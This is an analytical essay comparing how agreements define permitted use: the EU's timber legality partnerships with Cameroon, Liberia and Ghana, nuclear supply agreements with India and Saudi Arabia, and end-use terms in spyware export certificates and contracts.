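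The Commission also blamed waning political resolve, which is hard to measure but plausible for two reasons. Cameroon's timber exports had shifted towards Asia, so a licence for the European market was worth less to the government and its companies. A 12-month Pulitzer Center investigation, which Fern cites, also concluded that Cameroon's state apparatus was often complicit in illegal logging, and officials who profit from untracked wood have little reason to finish a system for tracking it.

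Critics objected mainly to how the EU ended the agreement. The two sides had agreed in March 2023 to review it together. The final review, in July 2024, offered three scenarios that kept the VPA and a fourth that ended it by consensus. In August, before the two sides had discussed the review, the head of the EU delegation told Cameroon's forest minister that the European Commission would end the agreement unilaterally. The ministry said it "strongly deplored" the decision and published the review itself. The Commission cited the review as evidence that licensing had not started and that controls were not working, but did not mention its recommendations.

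The Sustainable Development Institute, a Liberian campaign group, defends Cameroon's record, citing European Forest Institute research that found the agreement improved forest governance between 2007 and 2022. The campaign group adds that Cameroon had connected SIGIF2 to road checkpoints. Fern concedes that Cameroon's VPA met serious resistance and had less support from local groups than other VPAs did. Fern's *Strong partnerships must build on two decades of FLEGT results* accepts that cancelling some VPAs may be right, provided an independent assessment comes first.

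The European Parliament consented to ending the agreement with Cameroon in June 2025. In an accompanying resolution, passed by 557 votes to 75 with 37 abstentions, it regretted the termination but called it the best option available (European Parliament, *EU/Cameroon Voluntary Partnership Agreement*, 2025).

The VPA renewed itself every seven years unless one side gave 12 months' notice, and by then the EU had missed the cut-off at the end of November 2024. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/1976* (2025), adopted in July 2025, therefore approved two ways to end the agreement: ordinary termination on 12 months' notice, or a joint declaration ending it on 30 November 2025. The joint declaration needed Cameroon's signature, but Fern's *Cameroon’s VPA ends, but Parliament’s resolution reinforces EU accountability* (2025) noted two days after that date that the government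 had not formally consented.

### Liberia: a tracking system without licences

Liberia signed its VPA in 2011, and the agreement entered into force in December 2013. Licensing was originally due by 2014. The joint committee later moved the target to 2017 and then to 2020, and most recently the two sides discussed December 2026. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the European Commission called that date unrealistic and recommended terminating the agreement.

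Liberia's problem was more a failure to act on its definition and database than a lack of either. It had a working tracking system, LiberTrace, which Cameroon did not fully have. But allAfrica recounts a string of logging scandals, along with a 2023 Associated Press report, based on diplomatic sources, that Liberia might have a "parallel system" for exporting illegal timber. A tracking system records only the logs that people enter into it, so better software will not help much if officials let other logs leave the port.

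The Commission gave Liberia more credit than it gave Cameroon, acknowledging progress on public participation and some legal reforms, but concluded that the VPA did not help Liberia reach its own objectives for the forest sector. It is odd for one party to judge whether an agreement met the other's objectives, and many Liberians disagreed. Writing for the Sustainable Development Institute in *Cancelling the Liberian VPA*, Waylaun credits the agreement with LiberTrace, better enforcement of laws on community and land rights, and US$4.3 million in income for communities. Former president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf asked the EU to keep the agreement.

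Accounts of the Liberian government's position differ. Waylaun says that the government strongly opposed cancellation at a joint committee meeting in November 2024 and that its foreign ministry later wrote to the Commission. A milder report on allAfrica says that the government "listened" to the proposal at that meeting and asked for a formal communication. Both may be accurate, since individual officials can object while a government reserves its position. The head of Liberia's Environmental Protection Agency challenged the termination at the meeting, according to the NGO Coalition of Liberia's *Civil Society and Communities' Expectations for a mutually beneficial EU Forest Partnership* (2025).

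The European Parliament approved the termination on 17 June 2026 with 92 percent in favour, according to Mongabay's *EU votes to end illegal logging agreement with Liberia* (2026). A French Socialist member told Mongabay that his group had opposed cancellation and that centrist, right-wing and far-right parties pushed it through, but the large margin suggests that many of his colleagues did not vote against it. The Council adopted the decision on 10 July. The Council of the European Union's *Decisión (UE) 2026/1771 del Consejo* (2026) states that the agreement lapses 12 months after the EU gives written notice, so it should remain in force until at least July 2027.

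The day before the vote, 38 civil society organisations from nine VPA countries protested that the EU was ending the two agreements without following the agreed participatory mechanisms or the termination clauses. The complaint about termination clauses looks weak in Liberia's case, because either side could leave on 12 months' notice without proving a breach. The complaint about participation is stronger, because Liberian groups and communities had spent years in forums that the VPA created but learned of the decision after the EU had made it.

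The EU proposes to replace both VPAs with Forest Partnerships, which are memorandums of understanding rather than binding trade treaties. Fern says that their governing secretariats exclude civil society. The Commission says it will consult widely on Cameroon's partnership. Ending the VPAs changes very little for European importers, because neither country had licences in place. People who used the agreement to question their own government lose the most.

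The EU ended both agreements because the partner country had not built the system for applying the agreed definition of "legal", not because of a dispute over what the definition meant. The Commission's proposals do not cite any arbitration ruling, and they did not need one. Arbitrators could have interpreted the definition, but the simplest remedy for the missing system was to leave the agreement.

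### Wood the definitions missed

The negotiators designed VPAs mainly for companies that fell selected trees and leave the forest standing, but much tropical timber now comes from land cleared for farming. Hewitt reviewed the legality definitions of Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Ghana, Indonesia, Liberia and the Republic of the Congo to see whether inspectors could use them to identify illegal wood from such clearance. This was a desk study with a small number of interviews, so it does not show what inspectors found in practice.

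All six definitions had adequate checks on how a company clears land, including whether it follows tax and environmental rules, but none had everything needed to check how officials had granted the permit. Only Indonesia had a specific permit for clearing forest. Its checks started once the permit existed, so an auditor could confirm that a company held one without learning whether it had bribed someone to get it. In the Central African Republic, neither of the two permit types seemed to cover clearing land for farming.

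This is a serious gap because, in the countries that Forest Trends had studied closely, most wood from cleared forest appeared to be illegal. If the definition can't be used to identify this illegal wood, some of it can enter the licensed supply chain with valid papers. Hewitt suggests that negotiators may not have considered cleared forest a priority, or may have avoided the subject to reach agreement on other matters.

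Export licensing does not reach small-scale logging for local buyers. Ghana's definition of legal timber covers wood sold domestically, but FLEGT licences are checked at export, so a carpenter in Kumasi has no use for one. An article that Forest Trends republished in October 2025 estimates that 70 percent of logging in Ghana and 65 percent in Cameroon is illegal. Forest Trends also reports that field audits in Ghana suggest high levels of compliance among logging companies. Both findings can be true because auditors visit companies with contracts, and much of the illegal wood probably comes from people without them.

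The agreement also did not reach exports to other buyers. According to the same article, Ghana sent about 540,000 metric tons of rosewood to China between 2012 and 2019, despite several national export bans. Ghana's VPA was in force throughout that period, although licensing had not begun.

### Customary rights and unjust law

In many West and Central African countries, communities hold forest land by custom, but statutes often descend from colonial laws that gave the land to the state. Forest Peoples Programme's *Legality without justice?* (2014) argues that VPA negotiators relied on statutes at the expense of customary and international law. The group also warned that licensing without land reform could legitimise unjust laws. The EU's 2003 plan had defined illegal timber as wood harvested in violation of national laws, without saying what counted as national law. The EU issued more detailed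 guidance in 2012, after negotiators had concluded the five African VPAs then in force or awaiting implementation.

The modest version of this charge is that a licence can certify wood from land that a community considers stolen, which follows from basing the definitions on national law. The more serious version is that a VPA leaves such communities worse off than they would have been without one, because it provides money and inspectors to enforce that law.

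Two studies cited by Lewis and Bulkan in *The political logics of EU-FLEGT in Thailand's multistakeholder negotiations* support the more serious charge. A 2017 study by Setyowati and McDermott found that Indonesia's VPA narrowed the range of people and wood that counted as legal, potentially reducing local people's access to timber. A 2018 study of Indonesian furniture makers by Maryudi and Myers concluded that the legality system favoured businesses that were already dominant.

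Lewis and Bulkan's own study examined Thailand's negotiations from 2013 to 2021, using documents and 18 interviews. Civil society groups gained access to officials they had rarely been able to challenge. But government and industry largely decided which demands on land and timber rights to concede, and the stated aim gradually shifted from reducing illegal logging to promoting legal timber. The study shows how a dispute over who owns a forest can become a technical discussion about which permit to list. With only 18 interviews, and with Thailand's VPA not yet concluded, it cannot show what happened to anyone's land.

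A legality definition does not have to entrench unjust law, and Liberia is the best evidence of this. Its campaigners defended the VPA because they thought it had helped enforce the Community Rights Law and the Land Rights Act. Ghana's drafters excluded contracts that a minister had granted alone, which shows that a definition can also be stricter than national law. Entrenchment is likely where the statute is unjust and the treaty contains only a promise to reform it, because the licence rewards compliance with the statute in the meantime. Ghana now issues licences while reforms to the ownership of trees are still being proposed. allAfrica's *Ghana* describes a stakeholder platform, launched in February 2026, to support these reforms, one of which would give farmers rights to the trees on their own farms.

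### Effects on illegal logging

Researchers know more about how VPAs changed forest politics than about how much illegal logging they prevented. Cerutti and colleagues (2021), whose work Lewis and Bulkan summarise, found that the VPA processes in Cameroon, Ghana and Indonesia improved participation and transparency in forest policymaking. These gains do not necessarily reduce illegal logging. Hansen, in *Examining the EU Forest Law Enforcement, Governance and Trade (FLEGT) action plan*, notes that scholars disagree considerably about the effects on both governance and deforestation.

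Forest loss is easier to measure, and the Commission cited it against Cameroon, which lost 900,000 hectares of forest cover between 2011 and 2022, about 5 percent of the total. This loss doesn't show that the VPA failed, because farmers and mining companies also clear forest, sometimes legally, and the figure includes no estimate of what Cameroon would have lost without the agreement. It is also hard to tell whether the agreements caused any improvements, because countries chose whether to negotiate, and those that signed may have differed from their neighbours from the start. Trade was also shifting to Asia at the same time. *EU FLEGT Facility*, a summary of lessons from the European Forest Institute, says that VPA countries now export more timber to Asia than to the EU.

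Only Indonesia has used the licence for long enough to study its effects, and because Indonesia already had its own legality system, the results may not apply elsewhere. In the other countries, studies can measure only the effects of negotiating and preparing for the scheme.

This also complicates the Commission's decision to judge VPAs largely by whether they led to licences. Fern's *Ghana’s VPA process* criticised an official evaluation for using a simple "licence/no licence" test that ignored years of reform. Fern has a point about the reforms, but a licence was the central promise of the trade agreement the EU had offered, and after 13 years it was reasonable to ask why no licence had been issued. Ghana would have failed the same test until August 2025, which suggests that the test is a poor guide to which agreements will eventually work.

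### What a licence is worth under the deforestation law

The EU adopted its Deforestation Regulation in 2023 to replace the earlier timber regulation, which a FLEGT licence satisfied in full. The new regulation requires wood to be both legal and "deforestation-free", with a cut-off date of 31 December 2020, and importers must submit a statement that they have checked this. The EU has postponed the regulation's start more than once. In December 2025 it moved the start date to 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies.

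A licence satisfies only the legal half of the new test. Fern's *Ghana’s FLEGT licences are here!* explains that importers of licensed wood need no further legality checks but still have to check sustainability, and that the "green lane" the EU once promised no longer exists. A licence shows that a company had the right to cut a tree, but not what happened to the forest afterwards. ATIBT therefore overstates the value of Ghana's licences when it tells buyers that they create a presumption of compliance with the whole regulation.

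The licence still saves importers work, because legality is harder to check from a distance than deforestation. An importer in Hamburg can compare satellite images of a plot from before and after the cut-off date, but cannot easily find out whether a landowner in Ghana consented to the harvest.

The new test also addresses part of the gap that Hewitt found. If a company clears a forest for oil palm after 2020, the wood should fail the deforestation test even if a minister signed every permit. The cut-off date applies whatever national law allows, so the EU no longer has to establish whether the permit was honestly granted. But producer countries did not negotiate that date. A government that spent a decade agreeing with the EU on a definition of legal timber now has to meet a second requirement that the EU wrote alone.

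The regulation also gave the European Commission an argument for ending the two VPAs. Its preamble invites the EU to work with VPA countries towards licensing "where relevant and agreed", but does not define "relevant". The Commission interpreted the word to mean that an agreement was on track to achieve its objectives and still matched current priorities, and concluded that Cameroon's agreement was not relevant.

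## Nuclear supply: the meaning of "peaceful purposes" in India and after

The timber agreements defined permitted use by reference to law, but agreements to supply nuclear technology mostly define it by purpose. The buyer may use a reactor and its fuel only for peaceful purposes. When Canada agreed in 1956 to give India a research reactor, the two governments did not settle whether "peaceful purposes" could include a nuclear explosion. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor and maintained that it had broken no promise.

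### A reactor for "peaceful purposes only"

Canada gave India the CIRUS reactor as part of its contribution to the Colombo Plan, an aid programme for Asia. According to NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), the agreement of 28 April 1956 limited the reactor to "peaceful purposes only". Canada would pay for design, manufacturing and supervision, and India would provide the site and local labour. The two governments left the supply of fuel to a later arrangement. The narrator of a newsreel about the signing, Learning on Screen's *Canada/India Atom Plant*, predicted, largely correctly, that once the reactor was running "India will have complete control".

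CIRUS burned natural uranium and needed heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) to keep a chain reaction going. The United States sold India the heavy water under a contract of 16 March 1960. India could use it only in connection with "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", according to the clause the State Department (1970) quoted in a telegram to its embassy in New Delhi. The clause does not define "peaceful" or mention explosives.

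Any such reactor also makes plutonium, which a separate plant can extract from the used fuel for use in new fuel or a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb used 6 kilograms, according to *Stopping the Indian Bomb* (1987), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, which draws on declassified papers, reports an estimate that India could make up to 12 kilograms a year.

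Canada tried to deal with the plutonium in a secret letter to Prime Minister Nehru in February 1960. An American official summarised the letter in *Safeguards* (1960), a State Department record of a conversation with the Canadian diplomat Harry Williamson. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and India would use them, and any plutonium made from them, only for peaceful purposes. India's own Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although the letter's drafters admitted that nobody could tell it apart from plutonium made in the Indian fuel beside it.

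The American told Williamson that this meant Canada had no safeguards, the accounts and inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Williamson conceded, off the record, that Canada had made a mistake. Three days later he called back and argued that Canada had been unable to add safeguards in a supplementary agreement because the 1956 agreement had contained none. He also argued that if Canada had held out, India might have finished the reactor alone with its own fuel, and that a failure would have damaged Canada's prestige. Canada had committed itself to the reactor before bargaining for inspections, which left it very little to bargain with.

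### Warnings before the test

Canadian officials were "unsettled" in 1968 to discover that India might be developing a nuclear device, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents. Two years later, the State Department argued in a telegram that the technology of a peaceful nuclear explosive was indistinguishable from that of a weapon, so developing one was "tantamount" to developing nuclear weapons. An explosion using CIRUS plutonium would therefore fall outside the uses permitted by the heavy water contract. Ten years after the sale, the department was not sure that India knew this was how the United States interpreted "peaceful purposes", so it asked its embassy.

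The United States put its interpretation to India in a diplomatic note of 16 November 1970, which mentioned CIRUS and the heavy water. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a "blackout" of Indian statistics on plutonium production led Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau to warn India directly that Canadian plutonium should not go into any kind of nuclear device.

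India accepted neither interpretation and insisted on freedom to use nuclear technology "for any peaceful purposes", explosives included. In February 1972 State Department analysts predicted that India would probably call a "peaceful" explosive consistent with its agreements. The following month David Schneider, who ran the department's India desk, told a Canadian diplomat that any punishment for a test would depend on whether it violated existing agreements. So the governments knew more than two years before the test that they disagreed about what "peaceful purposes" meant, but they left the wording unchanged.

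India exploded its device underground on 18 May 1974. *The Peaceful Explosion* gives the official yield as 12 kilotons but considers about 8 more likely. The Indian government said it was exploring mining techniques and ways to get more oil out of reservoirs. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable sent on the day of the test, Schneider (1974) wrote that the United States had "a problem" with India if the plutonium came from CIRUS. He had also reviewed India's earlier statements and found "no dissimulation". A year before the test, Indira Gandhi had said that India was studying the "ecological and geological aspects of nuclear explosives".

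### India's argument, step by step

India's case can be reconstructed as follows:

1. The agreements required India to use the reactor, the heavy water and the plutonium for peaceful purposes.
2. Whether a use is peaceful depends on what it is for, not on the kind of device involved.
3. The explosion was for civil research, such as work on mining and oil recovery.
4. The Canadian and American warnings were the suppliers' own interpretation, which India had never accepted.
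5. Therefore India broke no agreement.

The wording gives this argument some support, since both suppliers chose the word "purposes" and the heavy water contract expressly allowed research. A peaceful nuclear explosion was also a plausible idea at the time, as the United States had spent years testing nuclear explosives for excavation and gas extraction under Project Plowshare.

The United States answered that the purpose can't matter, because a device that moves rock can also destroy a city. That is a good reason to ban such devices, but a less convincing interpretation of a phrase about purposes. The suppliers had a better argument, based on what they must have intended. *Stopping the Indian Bomb* makes this kind of argument about another Indian reactor agreement, and objects to any reading that defeats the rights the agreement was meant to confer. By that reasoning, a country that insisted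 on peaceful use could hardly have meant to help its customer learn to make a bomb. But a supplier that let its customer inspect itself had shown little concern about that possibility, which weakens the argument.

The warnings give the suppliers' case only limited support, because they came a decade after the heavy water contract and about 14 years after the reactor agreement, and one party can't rewrite a contract by announcing how it understands it. Schneider acknowledged by cable that the Indians "do not agree with our interpretation". But because of the warnings, India could not claim surprise when its suppliers treated the test as a breach.

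India's argument is weakest on the purpose of the explosion. *Oh Canada!* (Cirincione, 2006) reports that India now admits it was testing a weapon design. If so, India broke its promise even on its own understanding of "peaceful". But outsiders had no good way to prove this in 1974, because CIRUS was not under international inspection. A Canadian regulator had warned in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

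The State Department then made India's position easier to defend. It told people who asked about the test that India had "commingled" American and Indian heavy water, so nobody could establish the origin of the plutonium "conclusively". It also admitted that all the heavy water in CIRUS had been American at the start. *Stopping the Indian Bomb* estimates that such a reactor loses about 0.3 percent of its heavy water a year. At that rate, even counting from 1960, India would have needed to replace only about 4 percent by 1974. Unless India had deliberately removed the American water, nearly all of it would still have been in the reactor.

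Another part of the US government, the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to press the point. Its *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (August 1974) argued that there was a "compelling political need" to raise CIRUS with India, because other countries that might build a bomb were watching the response. But it advised waiting until the United States had obtained assurances about Tarapur, a pair of American-built power reactors in India. A supplier with several projects in one country may hesitate to enforce the terms of any one of them.

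### The words and the missing inspectors

The missing safeguards at CIRUS probably did more to make India's test possible, while the wording of the agreements did more to muddle the response. If inspectors had been at the reactor but the wording had stayed the same, they could have reported that India was separating plutonium and moving it out of civil use. India could have replied that a peaceful explosion was a civil use, but the suppliers would at least have had time to argue and to hold back fuel or equipment. If the agreements had banned nuclear explosives but nobody had inspected the reactor, India could still have built the device in private, though its suppliers would have had a much clearer legal case after the explosion.

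Canada's agreements with India on its next reactor project there, the Rajasthan power station, also required both governments to use the plutonium "only for peaceful purposes". This wording is recorded in the preamble to a later safeguards agreement published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. India had to accept inspection at Rajasthan but not at CIRUS, and it used CIRUS plutonium for the test. This fits the view that inspection mattered more than wording, but it is weak evidence, because a country with one uninspected reactor has little reason to divert material from an inspected one.

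Inspection also has limits. *Stopping the Indian Bomb* describes PREFRE, the Indian plant that extracted plutonium from Rajasthan's fuel under IAEA safeguards. Measurements at such a plant are uncertain by at least 1 percent, and in practice by as much as 10 percent. If PREFRE processed the 1,300 kilograms of plutonium in Tarapur's used fuel, between 13 and 130 kilograms could go missing within the margin of error. Inspection may also reveal a breach too late to prevent it, because a country needs one to three weeks to turn plutonium oxide into a bomb, while the IAEA could take about six months to evaluate a discrepancy, report it and decide what to do. An inspector's accounts are still better verification than a promise about motives.

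After the test, Canada cut off virtually all nuclear assistance to India without waiting for a ruling on what "peaceful" meant, and the United States restricted its cooperation. The Soviet Union then supplied reactor fuel and equipment in Canada's place. *Stopping the Indian Bomb* argues that Canada's withdrawal did not release India from its promise about CIRUS. That may be right in law, but Canada had no inspectors to check whether India was keeping the promise.

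The Tarapur agreement had a different gap, concerning how long its restrictions lasted. It was to "remain in force for a period of thirty (30) years", until 1993. India took this to mean that its peaceful-use promise and the inspections would both end then, leaving it free to use all of Tarapur's plutonium in bombs. The State Department maintained that both obligations lasted as long as the material did. *Stopping the Indian Bomb* calls India's reading implausible because it would mean the United States had agreed to keep supplying fuel whose plutonium no safeguard would ever cover. Fuel shipped in 1987, for example, would not yield usable plutonium until about 1993.

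### Banning the device instead of judging the purpose

After 1974 the main suppliers stopped relying on the word "peaceful" alone. They formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 1978 guidelines call for the buyer to give a formal assurance excluding any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of the same year added a similar guarantee to Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the provision that governs American nuclear cooperation agreements. The buyer must promise not to use what it receives for any nuclear explosive device, for research on one, or for any other military purpose. This rules out using American material even for a nuclear explosion with a civilian purpose, such as digging a canal.

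Under this rule, compliance depends largely on the physical object rather than the government's motive. This makes a government's stated reasons irrelevant, but it also rules out any genuine civil uses nuclear explosives might have.

The 1978 Act also tightened inspection requirements. From 1980 it banned exports of American reactor fuel to any country that lacked recognised nuclear-weapon status and had not put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. India refused to do so. It demanded the original terms of the Tarapur agreement, which predated the Act, and warned that a halt in supply would breach the agreement and release India from its own duties under it. France took over the fuel supply in 1982, which avoided a confrontation.

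### What the US-India agreement allows

These rules kept the United States from supplying India, which had nuclear weapons and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2006 Congress allowed the president to waive several provisions of the Atomic Energy Act for India. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2010) lists these provisions. On 10 October 2008 the two countries signed an *Agreement for Cooperation* on civil nuclear energy.

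Article 1(M) defines peaceful purposes to "include" the use of information, nuclear material, equipment or components in fields such as research, power generation, medicine, agriculture and industry. It excludes military purposes and any "nuclear explosive device", including research to develop one. India's 1974 argument would fail under this definition, because an explosive built for mining is still a nuclear explosive device.

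The drafters then listed some uses that serve soldiers but do not count as military:

- supplying power to a military base from "any power network"
- producing radioisotopes for diagnosis, therapy and sterilisation in military medicine
- "other similar purposes" that both parties agree on.

The electricity exception is practical, since a power company cannot keep one reactor's electricity from a single customer on the grid. It covers a radar station on the public grid, whatever the station's military role, but doesn't obviously cover a reactor built to power one base through its own cable. The medical exception depends on what the isotope does for a patient rather than on who employs the doctor. Exceptions can be added only if both governments agree, so the definition can adapt without becoming a self-judging clause.

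Article 9 turns the definition into a prohibition that covers material "produced through the use of" what the supplier sends. This wording addresses an older argument about CIRUS. India had used plutonium from CIRUS to fuel an experimental breeder reactor, which makes more plutonium than it consumes. *Stopping the Indian Bomb* argued that the promise of peaceful use should apply to each new generation of plutonium, though the operative words quoted from the 1956 and 1960 agreements did not make this explicit.

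However, Article 9 lists nuclear material, equipment and components but not "non-nuclear material", the category in which the agreement places heavy water. The omission is surprising because the United States had supplied heavy water for CIRUS. It probably matters little in practice, because Article 10 puts plutonium made with American heavy water under permanent inspection.

The agreement handles mixed material better. If an Indian-built reactor gets 40 percent of its uranium from the United States, American rights over reprocessing, storage and transfer apply to 40 percent of the plutonium. The same proportional rule covers heavy water. If a rule like this had applied in 1974, the State Department could not have settled the matter by calling the material "commingled".

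The largest exception concerns India's own programme. Under Article 2(4), nothing in the agreement affects what either country does with material and facilities that it developed independently. Cirincione objected to this feature of the deal in 2006, before the final text existed, because about a third of India's reactors would escape inspection and imported fuel for the civil reactors would free Indian uranium for the military ones. He thought India could increase its production from between 6 and 10 weapons a year to 30. Even if his estimate was wrong, a buyer can obey a limit on its use of imported uranium and still have more uranium for bombs.

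### Who checks, and what follows a breach

The IAEA checks India's use of American supplies under a safeguards agreement written for India, and India must accept these safeguards "in perpetuity". Either government can also ask for a report on the other's inventories of material covered by the deal. The safeguards and the ban on explosives continue after the agreement ends, for as long as the material remains in the country and usable, which closes the gap India found in the Tarapur text. If the IAEA decides it can no longer apply safeguards, the two governments "should consult and agree" on another way to check, but the agreement provides no ready substitute if they can't agree.

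The IAEA can establish facts, but it doesn't decide disputes about what the agreement means. Article 15 provides only that the parties will negotiate "promptly". If the United States and India disagree over plutonium, they have no tribunal to settle the matter, unlike Ghana and the EU, whose timber agreement provides for binding arbitration.

After a suspected breach, the two sides must consult. Either side can then end the agreement by giving a year's notice and its reasons. It can stop cooperating sooner if "it determines" that talks have failed, so each side decides this for itself. A breach counts as material only if it meets the Vienna Convention's definition. If the complaint concerns safeguards, a finding of non-compliance by the IAEA's board is a "crucial factor".

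The government that ends cooperation may also demand the return of its goods and any plutonium made with them. But it has to pay fair market value and removal costs first, and consider the effect on the other country's electricity supply. The parties acknowledged in the agreement that a demand for return would have "profound implications" for their relations. Radioactive fuel is also hard to move, so the threat to stop future supply is probably more useful than the right of return.

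The agreement does not list a nuclear test as an automatic ground for ending cooperation. A bomb made entirely through India's independent programme would not breach Article 9, though the United States could still give notice of termination. Before ending the agreement, the parties would also have to consider whether the problem resulted from a "changed security environment" or from similar actions by other states. India could cite this provision if a rival had tested first.

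Canada has also resumed nuclear trade with India. Canadian Manufacturing's *Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission finalizes co-operation agreement with India* describes the newer terms, under which Canadian exports may go only to Indian facilities under IAEA safeguards. The Tribune's *India, Canada ink 2.6 bn uranium supply pact* reports a long-term contract worth C$2.6 billion between the Canadian company Cameco and India's Department of Atomic Energy.

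### Saudi Arabia and the line at enrichment

The current argument is about how close a peaceful programme may come to producing a bomb. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement on 22 July 2026, and the Trump administration sent it to Congress in late August. The main dispute is over uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and weapons need more than 90 percent, but the same technology can produce both.

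The text includes a pathway to enrichment of up to 20 percent in Saudi Arabia, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The US-India agreement has the same ceiling, but India already had nuclear weapons. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, explains in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) that Saudi enrichment depends on a two-year joint study of whether it would be commercially viable. According to the Korea Times' *Nuclear safeguards must be strengthened, not compromised* (2026), written before the text was public, a negative result would leave Saudi Arabia free to enrich alone or with other partners after ten years. If that is right, the study can delay enrichment but not rule it out.

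President Trump has described the terms differently. Homeland Security Newswire's *U.S.‑Saudi Nuclear Deal Invites Proliferation Risks … Unless Safeguards Are Written In* (2026) reports that he posted there would be "no enrichment". He also made the deal conditional on Saudi Arabia normalising relations with Israel, which the text does not require. Two side letters on implementation remain classified, and the Arms Control Association thinks they probably contain further terms on enrichment. Outsiders therefore can't be sure they have the whole definition of permitted use.

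Verification is in dispute too. Saudi Arabia has accepted ordinary IAEA inspection of the sites it declares but not the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. US law requires the protocol before a president submits such a deal, unless the president sends Congress a report justifying an exception. Trump sent one in November 2025, and the two governments wrote a separate safeguards agreement instead. According to Reuters, which saw the text, enrichment may take place only at a "covered site", where inspectors can go anywhere on two hours' notice if they are already there and on 24 hours' notice otherwise (*UN nuclear watchdog chief*, The Times of Israel).

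That provides fast access only to the places where Saudi Arabia has agreed to work, and a secret plant would be somewhere else. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, called the terms "very satisfactory" in November, and the agency's board approved them. Grossi was also running for UN secretary-general, and the United States can veto candidates for that post. There is reason to worry about a secret plant, because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that Saudi Arabia will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does.

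On 3 December AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month. It may also reopen the stricter definition of peaceful purposes in the United Arab Emirates' 2009 agreement with the United States. The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing in that agreement, but kept a right to renegotiate if another country in the region obtained better terms.

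## Spyware: end-use certificates and contracts with police and intelligence agencies

Nuclear supply agreements eventually gave inspectors material to count. Spyware, which secretly copies messages and other data from a phone, leaves much less to inspect, and its buyers are police forces and intelligence agencies that work in secret. A government that buys it usually makes two promises about its use, one to the supplier's state, which grants the export licence, and one to the company, in the contract of sale.

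### The licence and the contract

The buyer makes its promise to the supplier's state in an end-use certificate, a signed statement of who will use controlled goods and for what. Israeli exporters must attach one to their licence applications, and the Israeli Ministry of Defense considers it when deciding whether to approve the export. On the general form, the ministry's *End Use / User Certificate* (2014), the buyer names the end user and promises that nobody else will use the goods and that it will not pass them on to anyone except the Israeli supplier. These terms mainly control who ends up with the goods, and the buyer fills in the purpose in its own words.

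A ban on transferring the goods may be enough for rifle sights, but an intelligence agency can misuse spyware without transferring it to anyone. So both the end-use certificate and the contract need to limit how the buyer uses the spyware. A single operation may then have to comply with the buyer's national law, the certificate and the contract, and a different body applies each of them.

### Israel's certificate of December 2021

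Israel rewrote its end-use certificate for cyber and intelligence systems after a series of scandals over Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. According to KUNR's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026), researchers say Pegasus can turn a phone into a recording device. It has turned up on the phones of journalists, activists and people close to Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist whom Saudi agents murdered in 2018. In November 2021 the United States restricted American exports to NSO Group, alleging that it had enabled foreign governments to carry out "transnational repression". Israel's defence ministry published the new certificate on 6 December.

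Israel now issues an export licence only if the buyer promises to use the system solely to investigate and prevent terrorism and serious crime, according to Israel Defense's *Israel tightens cyber export supervision, ahead of US Summit for Democracy*. A serious crime is one that carries six years or more in prison under the buyer's national law (Forrester, 2021). Terrorism includes acts such as hostage taking and potentially fatal attacks, if the aim is "seriously intimidating a population" or "unduly compelling a government", in the wording Trends MENA quotes.

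Under these definitions, expressing an opinion or criticism, or presenting data about the state, does not "in and of itself" count as terrorism or serious crime. The buyer also may not use the system to harm people "merely due to" characteristics such as religion, sex or race, as Al-Monitor's *Israel updates regulations intelligence software exports* (2021) reports. If a buyer breaks the agreement, Israel can revoke the licence and have the system shut down, according to DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer* (2021).

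The six-year threshold is easy to check, but the buyer's parliament decides which offences meet it. A government that wants to use spyware against people who organise unlicensed protests can raise the maximum sentence for that offence from three years to seven. The exclusion for criticism should prevent the crudest abuses of this kind, but the words "in and of itself" and "merely" limit it to cases where criticism is the whole accusation. A government can usually add another allegation, such as receiving a leaked document.

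The certificate's effect is clearest in later contracts. When Italy bought spyware from another Israeli company in 2023, the contract contained a very similar list of protected characteristics. It also banned use against journalists and human rights activists, which the certificate did not.

### Paragon's contracts with Italy

That company was Paragon Solutions, whose founders include the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak. It markets itself as an ethical firm that works only with the United States and allied democracies, according to TRT World's *ICE now wields Israeli spyware that can hack any phone*. Its product, Graphite, can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything. In the attacks that made Graphite famous, the operator added the target to a WhatsApp group and sent a PDF file. The malicious code ran when the phone generated a preview of the file.

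The fullest account of the Italian contracts is COPASIR's *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025), a report by the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence agencies. The foreign intelligence agency, AISE, signed its contract in December 2023. The domestic agency, AISI, also began working with Paragon that year, on similar terms. The committee kept some details confidential but described several limits:

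- The agencies could not target devices or people from certain countries.
- The licence apparently did not cover a phone's microphone, camera or photo gallery.
- The agencies could not harm people simply because of their religion, race, political opinion or similar characteristics.
- They could not use the system against journalists and human rights activists.

A supplier can build the first two limits into the software by blocking a country's dialling code or leaving out a function. It can't build in the others, because a phone number doesn't show whether its owner is a human rights activist.

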